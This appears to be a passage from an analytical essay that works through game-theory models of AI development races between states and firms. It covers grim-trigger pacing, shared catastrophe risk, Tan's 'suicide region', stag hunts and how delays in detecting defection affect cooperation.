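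Being first is worth 80 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, so the expected gain is 16. Since that is more than c, which is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c were above 16, each country would prefer the baseline as long as the other kept to it, and the game would be a stag hunt.

When the other country is already accelerating, c doesn't affect the choice, because joining adds no danger and gains a country 16. So in this model, fear of a disaster can deter a country from starting a race but not from joining one already under way.

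### Repeated investment until AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, in which case the countries receive the payoffs in the table above and the game ends. With probability p it does not arrive, and they receive smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and, if only one accelerates, F for that country and E for the other. The players do not discount the future, so p weights later rounds as δ did before, except that the game now ends with a large payoff instead of none.

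If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, the baseline is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(C − F).

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating if AGI arrives, and the right side is what it loses if AGI does not. Suppose C = 3, D = 1, F = 5 and E = 0. A country that accelerates alone then gains 6 when AGI arrives and 2 in every round before that. The condition therefore fails whatever the value of p, and a country that can't respond to its rival has no reason to hold back.

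Grim trigger changes this. If both countries keep to the baseline throughout, each can expect 60 from the arrival of AGI and 3p/(1 − p) from the rounds before it. A country that accelerates now gets 66 if AGI arrives in this round. If it doesn't, the country gets 5 for the round, and then both accelerate until the end, which is worth 50 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation therefore holds when

60 + 3p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)66 + p[5 + 50 + p/(1 − p)].

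This simplifies to 6p² − 10p + 3 < 0, which holds when p is above about 0.39. With these payoffs, two countries could sustain joint pacing even if each new round had a 60 percent chance of producing AGI and ending the game.

That result is surprisingly hopeful for a game that somebody will win. Part of the reason is that the punishment includes the shared danger. If AGI does not arrive at once, the country that broke the agreement has reduced the value of a future arrival from 60 to 50, and it also loses 2 points in every later round of waiting.

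The confidence that each country needs in the other also depends on p.

| p | Pacing throughout | Accelerating now | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.3 | 62.8 | Accelerating always better |
| 0.5 | 63 | 61 | 81% |
| 0.67 | 66 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 87 | 64.2 | 10% |

The middle columns give a country's total payoff when its rival plays Grim. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, each country needs to be 81 percent sure that the other will pace before it is better off pacing too. Pacing becomes risk dominant only when the chance of arrival falls to one in three. A rumour that AGI was close could therefore end an agreement even if the perceived chance of arrival stayed well below 61 percent, the point at which pacing stops being an equilibrium.

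### How much racing helps the racer

Abraham and colleagues assume premise 3 when they set x below one half. They call it generally unrealistic that a slower country would be more likely to come first. But among the model's limitations, they allow that haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls the leading country. They also mention that the second country might benefit from the first's work, which would shrink or even reverse the difference between A and B.

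Whether a side gains from racing depends on how much racing adds to its chance of winning, which may differ between the two sides. Suppose country 1 is ahead and has a 70 percent chance of being first if both keep to the baseline. Accelerating alone would raise that to 80 percent, which is worth 8 with the payoffs above, less than the cost of 10. If country 2 accelerated alone, its chance would rise from 30 to 50 percent, which is worth 16. The leader would therefore prefer to pace, but the laggard would accelerate, giving the leader strong reason to follow.

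The RAND model also may understate the value of racing, because it assumes that a country that accelerates for one round has better odds only in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive and the rival responds, the odds return to even. Real head starts can last, because a developer keeps the chips, staff and research it has gained. If a country kept its 70 percent chance after the rival responded, with everything else unchanged, accelerating now would be worth 66 + 5p + p²/(1 − p), and grim trigger would work only when p was above about 0.82. The highest chance of arrival per round at which joint pacing can hold would fall from 61 to 18 percent.

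In the model, acceleration also has no effect on when AGI arrives. The value of p is the same whether both countries race or neither does, so they compete only over who will be first. If acceleration did bring AGI sooner, accelerating could become either more or less attractive. At a p of 0.5, pacing is worth 63 and accelerating 61. If acceleration by either country raised the chance of arrival from 50 to 75 percent a round, accelerating would be worth 63.3, and the agreement would fail because AGI would probably arrive before the rival could respond. But at a p of 0.9, where pacing is worth 87, doubling the chance of arrival from 10 to 20 percent would lower the value of accelerating from 64.2 to 60.4, because the accelerating country would give up years of steady returns for a prize it might not win.

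The chance of arrival may also rise as the technology matures, which Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. If both countries knew that AGI was certain to arrive by a particular round, they would accelerate in that round. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round, as in any game with a known end.

So premise 3 is plausible but not enough for the argument. Racing also has to raise a side's chances of winning by enough, and the advantage has to outlast the rival's response or bring victory before the rival can respond. A race in which each side quickly matches the other's gains is much closer to the ordinary repeated game.

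### A model in which repetition makes competition worse

Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play in a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

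This is expected for wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes, but for repetition it is the opposite of both the textbook result and what Abraham and colleagues found with grim trigger. The two findings need not conflict. In the grim-trigger model, a betrayed country returns to even odds in the next round, so a longer wait for AGI gives it more time to punish. If sabotage instead leaves a rival weaker in every later round, each extra round adds to the saboteur's gain, as it does for the winner in the toy model and in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment. More rounds would then favour sabotage even between patient governments.

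Root's game favours cooperation more when he adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AGI to others. A winner would face those dangers too, even if nobody were left to retaliate.

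## Whether a shared risk of disaster restores cooperation

The fourth premise is that no loss both sides would share outweighs the prize. Recent models give opposite results on this point, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival does when one side holds back.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The most hopeful model is in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

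At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its development so far, and each firm immediately sees the other's capability. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability stays at the threshold.

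A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β. In the main worked example, α is 2 and β is 1, so one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. If both firms gain a unit, each firm's profits grow about 2.7-fold. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the risk of disaster and its rival's response.

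Because the danger can grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm. Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The middle column gives the values when g is 0.5.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
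| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not on the firms' earlier moves. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, a leader near the threshold holds back to let it catch up, and firms with equal capabilities pace together.

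The cutoffs measure what a firm loses by slowing from full speed to the threshold pace. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's, for a net loss of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If only one slows down, its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so it loses 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The benefit is escaping the hazard. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between these two losses, so slowing down is worthwhile together but not alone. Each firm therefore wants to match its rival, whether that means slowing down or racing, which makes this an assurance problem.

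Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the threshold and a rival slightly behind. The leader slows to the pace of the threshold, and the rival, which keeps racing, soon catches up. If the rival then races on, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured relative to its initial profits, against 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival instead slows to the same pace when it catches up, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370. The leader risks losing 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should slow down if it is at least 17 percent sure that its rival will join it.

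Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, therefore, two firms that start level on the threshold can sustain pacing at any hazard where both want it. The public might want them to slow down at lower hazards, since the firms ignore other people's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of those losses into account.

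### Patience and punishment

Patience favours pacing in this model because a patient player gives more weight to the greater danger that a race reaches later on, rather than to future retaliation as in the ordinary repeated game. If we lower the discount rate in the example above from 3 to 2 and keep the same relation between distance and danger, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, and only pacing is an equilibrium. If we raise the rate to 4, the effective hazard falls to about 0.74. When the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience does not affect which equilibria exist.

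Faster safety research also helps on balance. In the same example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.26, because a racing frontier pulls ahead of the threshold more slowly. But it lowers the cutoffs further, to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up very little growth by pacing.

The firms can also use grim trigger, with permanent racing as the punishment. For a wider class of profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent joint pacing is an equilibrium if and only if each firm does at least as well from it as from joint racing, at every level of capability the firms would pass through. The result requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Under that limit, a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too, so the threat is credible, and no equilibrium leaves a firm worse off than joint racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, for example,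 joint pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, while a firm that broke away would set off a race worth 0.345.

Because retaliation is immediate, a firm that plays grim trigger loses nothing by cooperating at first with a rival that turns out to be a racer. The 17 percent in the earlier example arises only because the leader gave up its lead before finding out what its rival would do. If a rival could develop in secret for a while, grim trigger would also be risky.

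The starting point also matters, because if the frontier is already above the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up in less time than joint racing would take to raise their profits by about 13 percent. If the wait were longer, both would prefer to race. An agreement to pace that is possible early on may therefore become impossible a few years later, even if the technology becomes no more dangerous.

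### Adding a decisive lead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can win for good or collect a final prize. A lead raises the leader's profits and reduces the follower's, but the follower can always keep developing. Their result shows that a shared risk of disaster can support restraint between rivals who will go on competing. They do not test whether the same risk would restrain a side that expects to end the competition.

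To illustrate the difference, we can add a decisive lead to the version with a constant hazard of 0.9. Suppose that at any moment a race is as likely to produce a decisive lead as a disaster, and that a firm gets nothing if its rival gains a decisive lead. If both firms start racing together with even odds of winning, each prefers racing to joint pacing when the winner's prize is worth more than about 2.9 times what joint pacing would be worth to a firm with the same capability. If the firm that breaks away first has a 70 percent chance of winning, it gains by breaking away when the prize is worth more than about 2.1 times that amount.

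For prizes between those values, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each does better by racing first. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the disaster is as likely and as bad as before and each firm still sees the other's moves immediately. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that whether a shared danger restores cooperation also depends on the size of the prize and the advantage of starting first.

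### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, making the disaster worse does not delay the deployment of AGI.

Two players each decide whether to be the first to deploy. The leader pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a prize V, of which the follower may receive a share S. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and both players lose D. The payoffs are:

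Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)], however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[π(1 − S)]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players in that range deploy even though they expect a net loss.

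Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8, the investment costs 8, a disaster costs each side 100 and the winner keeps the whole prize. The suicide region then covers prizes between 10 and 35. With a prize of 30, the leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 8 = −4 and the follower's is −20, so a side that deploys expects to lose, but less than if it let its rival deploy. If a disaster cost each side 1,000, the region would run from 10 to 260.

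This follows from the assumption that if a player waits, its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting saves the player the cost of the investment but does not make it safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that does not strike can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about zero. If he gives that payoff to the player who waits, the loss from disaster no longer cancels out, and the prospect of a worse disaster deters a first strike.

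Tan's own numbers look very different if both players can wait. Suppose joint waiting is worth zero to each player and, if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| Prize 30, disaster cost 100 | B waits | B tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −20, −4 |
| A tries to deploy | −4, −20 | −12, −12 |

A prefers to wait if B waits and to deploy if B deploys, so this is a stag hunt. So is every other case in the suicide region, because the region's two boundaries are the points where leading becomes better than following and where leading becomes better than nobody deploying. A worse disaster extends the region by turning prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts, and it reduces the trust each side needs in order to wait. If the disaster's harm is set at 100, A should wait only if it is at least 67 percent sure that B will too. If the harm is 1,000, about 4 percent is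 enough.

Tan would reply that the race is already under way, so a player should assume that its rival will accelerate. This is how he distinguishes his model from RAND's, in which a large enough shared loss can keep a race from starting. But his assumption about the rival does not follow from the size of the disaster. A shared loss gives a player reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back makes the loss less likely. Restraint achieves nothing if the rival is sure to deploy, but it may prevent the disaster if the rival is waiting to see what the player does.

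Unlike a shared loss, a loss that falls on the leader alone doesn't cancel out. Tan therefore proposes that developers post capital before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To align the leader's choice with both players' interests, this liability would have to be twice the loss from the disaster, which he concedes nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. He also proposes sharing the prize. In the example where the disaster causes a loss of 100, guaranteeing the follower about 42 percent of the prize would achieve the same alignment.

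*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they race in this way when the market is large enough. But a rival's speed can change in this model. A firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off, as UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

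### When the payoffs alone make a stag hunt

Several writers argue that the risk of disaster is large enough to change the game even if the rivals play only once. The simplest version of this argument is in the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which responds to Hunter Ash's claim that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AGI. Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, and the loser cannot retaliate. He thinks deterrence would work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 percent.

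The essayist supposes that nothing happens if neither side builds, so R is zero. If one side builds, it loses control with probability q, and both sides suffer a loss D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is still q. The temptation payoff, T, is therefore (1 − q)W − qD. It falls below zero, which makes the game a stag hunt, when

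q > W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent, as Ash says. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The essay concludes that an agreement is feasible in principle as soon as the danger passes this threshold, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. That is correct, but the need for assurance is greatest just above the threshold. In this model, a side should hold back only if it believes the probability that the other will too is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). The table shows this minimum probability when doom is nine times as bad as victory is good.

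| Chance of losing control (q) | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | Building always better |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run two of the leading AI companies, have put the danger at 10 percent or more, according to the essay. With these payoffs, someone who put it at exactly 10 percent would have to be certain that a rival would hold back to justify holding back too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also criticizes, had argued that the fear that others will break out makes any arms-control equilibrium unstable, and that fear can still arise in a stag hunt.

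In a reply to the essay, one reader questions the ratio of D to W. An ambitious decision-maker might think that shaping the whole future would be as good as doom would be bad. A leader might also hope that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would arrive soon enough to save them from dying of old age. The essayist answers that few people in government think about extending their lives this way, but allows that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, W is larger for the decision-makers than for the public, which raises the threshold. The reader also suggests that losing might be less terrible than people assume, since the winner may share many of the loser's values. This would not change the threshold, because T does not depend on what the loser gets, but it would reduce the confidence each side needs.

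### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their survival. But a technology that could overpower every army would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn to control it. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. And the few people in charge of a successful project might gain enough power to end democracy at home.

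Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. (The table in the paper shows this game only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it is at least 11 percent sure that the other will. They say that the more states gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the less confidence they need in each other, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

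The payoffs for acting alone matter just as much as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race. If joint restraint still gives each state 10 and a joint race gives each 1, but a lone defector gets 9 and a lone cooperator gets −8, the game is still a stag hunt. A state now needs to be 90 percent sure that the other will cooperate before it does better by cooperating itself. Advocates of racing argue that a lone racer would do very well and a state that held back alone would do very badly, so a wide gap between the two joint outcomes is not enough to answer them.

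In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival would then build superintelligence. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build it, or more than 60 percent sure if it put its own chance of losing control at 40 percent.

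The dangers of an AI race are not all shared in the same way. A loss of control over AI would harm both states. A concentration of power would harm the winner's citizens, but the leaders who gained that power might welcome it, so whether this danger deters a state depends on who makes its decisions.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines more of these quantities in one model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage, running from 0 to 1. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win against one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

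The table shows the results of their formulas for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a state that races has an 82 percent chance of beating one that pauses.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Racing always better |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
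| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.50 | −0.41 | −0.93 | −0.92 | Pausing always better |

Roussel and colleagues call the top row Preemption, the stag hunt in the middle rows Trust, and the bottom row Safe Harmony. For equal states, Trust begins when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9 times. In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even if its rival races. Unlike Tan's follower, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely if it pauses, so pausing makes a catastrophe slightly less likely.

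The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because it has a better chance of winning when the leader pauses. If a catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad, the laggard prefers to pause too. A clear lead can therefore make cooperation harder or easier, depending on how much both sides fear a catastrophe.

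In this model, one of the two states still wins the prize after a pause, but safely, so joint pausing is worth 0.5 to each when the winner takes everything. In a single round, a decisive lead and a stable moratorium are therefore compatible. But as safety work succeeds, the risk that deters both states from racing shrinks while the prize remains. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, equal states would be in a stag hunt only if a catastrophe were at least 2.9 times as bad as victory is good, up from 1.6. Roussel and colleagues leave this change over time for later work, though they expect pausing to be rational only until more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

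They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether that concern would lead a government to give up a chance of supremacy. They take the 15 percent risk from surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely, so their thresholds are better read as illustrations than as estimates.

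### Whether these arguments need repetition

The forum essay and the moratorium paper change the payoffs of a single round until R exceeds T, as RAND's shared cost can. Cooperation then does not depend on repeated play. If they are right, a side that trusts the other to keep a pact has reason to keep it too, even without a threat of retaliation. A decisive lead would therefore not end cooperation by removing that threat, though a bigger prize could still end it by raising T above R.

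Katzke and Futerman also argue mostly from changed payoffs, but they bring in retaliation at two points. The first is the danger that a rival will attack pre-emptively because it is being left behind. The second is verification, which they say removes a state's reason to defect because the other would see it and defect as well. In a true stag hunt, a state that trusts the other has no reason to defect even if nobody would see it. Both forms of retaliation have to come before the lead is complete.

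Fudenberg and Koh's model contains both mechanisms. Above the upper cutoff, racing for ever is not an equilibrium, because the danger makes slowing down worthwhile even if the rival does not. Between the cutoffs, a firm gains from slowing down only if its rival joins it, so pacing depends on the rival's response. A shared danger too small to replace the shadow of the future can therefore still support cooperation, by reducing the temptation to race enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it.

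This makes premise 4 too strong as a general claim. A shared disaster can outweigh even a winner-takes-all prize, but only if it is bad and likely enough, and if holding back reduces the chance of it. Both sides must also believe that it outweighs the prize.

### When the sides judge the danger differently

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Real rivals may disagree a great deal about the danger. In the forum essay's payoffs, doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If A puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, A is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it were at least 26 percent sure that B would too. But B's estimate is below the 10 percent threshold, so building is its best choice whatever A does. If A knows this, its best choice is to build as well, even though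 it considers the race extremely dangerous.

In such a case, the less worried side determines the outcome. Making A more afraid doesn't help, because A's choice no longer affects whether somebody takes the risk. Persuading B that the danger is above 10 percent could help, and so could a sanction or a long enough future in which A can retaliate.

Doubt about the other side's beliefs can be enough to cause a race. If A and B both put the danger at 15 percent, each will hold back only if it is at least 63 percent sure that the other will too. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B considers the danger negligible, A can be at most 60 percent sure that B will hold back, so A will build even though B shares its view of the danger. Publishing the same safety evidence to both sides might therefore be useful even if it changed neither side's estimate of the danger, since each would learn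 what the other knows.

The sides may also disagree about whose system would be safer. Tan shows that if each player thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's, the cost of disaster again affects the decision, giving each an extra reason to go first. This saviour premium, as he calls it, equals D multiplied by the difference between the two estimated chances of safety. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, suppose A still thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but puts the probability for B's at only 0.7. Following is now worth −30 to A instead of −20. If both can wait, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence A needs rises from 67 to 76 percent. With a disaster cost of 1,000, it rises from 4 to 24 percent.

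So in this example, a greater danger still makes it easier for both rivals to wait, even if they distrust each other's competence. But if A is certain that B will deploy, a greater danger makes A more eager to deploy first. Fear of disaster can therefore lead a developer to support a pact, but it can also make that developer race harder than an unworried one if it gives up on the pact.

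## Whether defection is seen in time to be answered

The fifth premise is that a rival cannot detect racing and respond in time. In the models discussed so far, each side sees the other's move before the next round or, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, immediately. Real developers work in private, and a rival may learn of a breach only months later.

### The length of a round

A round of a repeated game is the time between one chance to respond and the next. For AI developers, that is how long one side takes to notice that the other has started racing, confirm it and respond. A defector collects the temptation payoff for that whole period, so slow detection lowers δ even if both players are patient and expect the rivalry to continue.

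Suppose both sides value a payoff one year away at 0.8 times the same payoff today. If each can detect and answer a breach within three months, δ is the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95. If that takes two years, δ is 0.8², or 0.64. The table treats Axelrod's payoffs as yearly rates.

| Time to detect and respond | δ | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | 3% |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 14% |
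| 2 years | 0.64 | 39% |
| 3 years | 0.51 | 91% |

Defection becomes risk dominant once the delay reaches about 2.3 years, and grim trigger can no longer sustain cooperation once it exceeds about 3.1 years.

A longer delay also gives the defector more time to win outright. In the toy model of a decisive lead, suppose that a side racing unseen has a 10 percent chance each year of gaining such a lead, which is then worth 11 points a year. If its rival responds within three months, the defector's chance of winning first is under 3 percent, and pacing can be sustained as long as that chance is no more than 19 percent. If the rival takes two years, the chance rises to 19 percent, but pacing can be sustained only if it is no more than 9 percent. The possibility of winning outright reduces the longest delay that pacing can withstand from 3.1 years to about 16 months.

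### Punishing the innocent

Detection can be unreliable as well as slow. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. In their equilibrium, whenever the price drops below a trigger level, all the firms compete for a fixed period and then resume colluding. No firm cheats, so every price war follows a slump in demand, and the firms know this. They have to compete anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't set off a price war.

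The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, with Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, both sides see an alarm that goes off in 5 percent of rounds when both cooperate and in 50 percent when one defects. After each alarm, both defect for a fixed number of rounds. With perfect observation, two rounds of punishment were enough to deter defection. With the alarm, it takes four, and each side averages 2.73 points a round instead of 3, although neither ever cheats. If the alarm catches only 25 percent of defections, the punishment has to last 13 rounds and the average falls to 2.50. If it catches only 20 percent, even permanent punishment doesn't deter defection.

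AI developers would face similar doubts. A rival's models could suddenly improve because of secret racing or a lucky discovery, and its electricity use could rise because of a training run or new customers. False alarms would also do more lasting harm than in a cartel. Firms can return to the old price after a price war, but after a year of racing in retaliation, both developers would have more advanced systems and safety work would be further behind.

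Checking more often shortens the round, but each check may then yield less evidence. A training run is harder to tell from ordinary growth with a month of electricity data than with a year of it. More frequent checks therefore help most when each one is reliable, as an inspection inside the laboratory might be.

### Models that stay internal

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also analyse a version of their pacing model in which each firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. Profits and danger depend on released models, and each firm sees its rival's capability only on release. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, where g is the safe pace and full speed is one. The rival cannot exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap if the first firm keeps racing.

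As before, whether pacing survives depends on how the effective hazard compares with the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium sustains joint pacing, however short the lag L. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium for any lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than a critical lag L*, at which racing in secret is worth as much as pacing.

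The table applies their formula to the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), with the same hazard at every distance above the safety threshold.

| Hazard | Critical lag (L*) | Gain in profits from secret racing at L* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing never holds | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing holds at any lag | – |

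The last column is easier to interpret than the model's time units, which are not years. It compares the secret racer's profits with what it would have earned by pacing, at the moment its rival's response reaches the market. An agreement can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. At a hazard of 0.6, it breaks down if secrecy can raise a firm's profits by more than 9 percent in that time, while at 0.9 it can withstand a gain of up to 84 percent.

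A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag. If secret racing could also produce a decisive lead, we would expect the critical lag to be shorter.

### Waiting for proof

Faster detection can only help pacing in that model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that it can also do harm. In their model, each of two firms develops the technology at full speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. Only development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both have stopped, and each firm keeps profiting from what it has already built. Each firm therefore needs to detect when its rival has stopped, rather than when it has started to race.

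If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by the time the danger outweighs a firm's gain from going further. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

Now suppose the news arrives after a random delay. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival's work continues to risk disaster. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the limit on the average delay is 15 times the average time to disaster. Stopping first can therefore be worthwhile even if the news has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before the disaster, because a safe outcome is worth so much more than a race.

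With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they keep going for a while. If the news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

#### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. In the example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. The outcome depends on trust, the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

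- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.
- If trust is intermediate, rational firms may all stop at an agreed time, but racing for ever is an equilibrium too. Neither firm is willing to stop first on its own.
- If trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it saw proof of a stop. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that shrinks as trust grows.

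The boundaries between these zones move when detection gets faster. The table gives them for the example, in which a race takes one unit of time on average to end in disaster. The last column is for a pair of firms with 8.3 percent trust.

| Average delay | Only racing below | High trust above | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Joint stop possible |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | Only racing |
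| 1 | 11% | 11% | Only racing |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% | Racing for ever no longer certain |

Halving the average delay in learning whether a rival has stopped, from 4 to 2, makes a joint stop impossible for these firms. A firm that is supposed to stop at the agreed time can instead keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is crazy, waiting for proof gains the firm 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. If the rival is rational, waiting loses the firm 5.9 when the average delay is 4, but only 4.5 when it is 2, because the proof comes sooner. At 8.3 percent trust (the probability that the rival is rational), the expected gain from waiting is 0.40. The expected loss is 0.49 with the longer delay, so the firm stops. With the shorter delay it is 0.38, so the firm waits, and because its rival reasons in the same way, neither stops.

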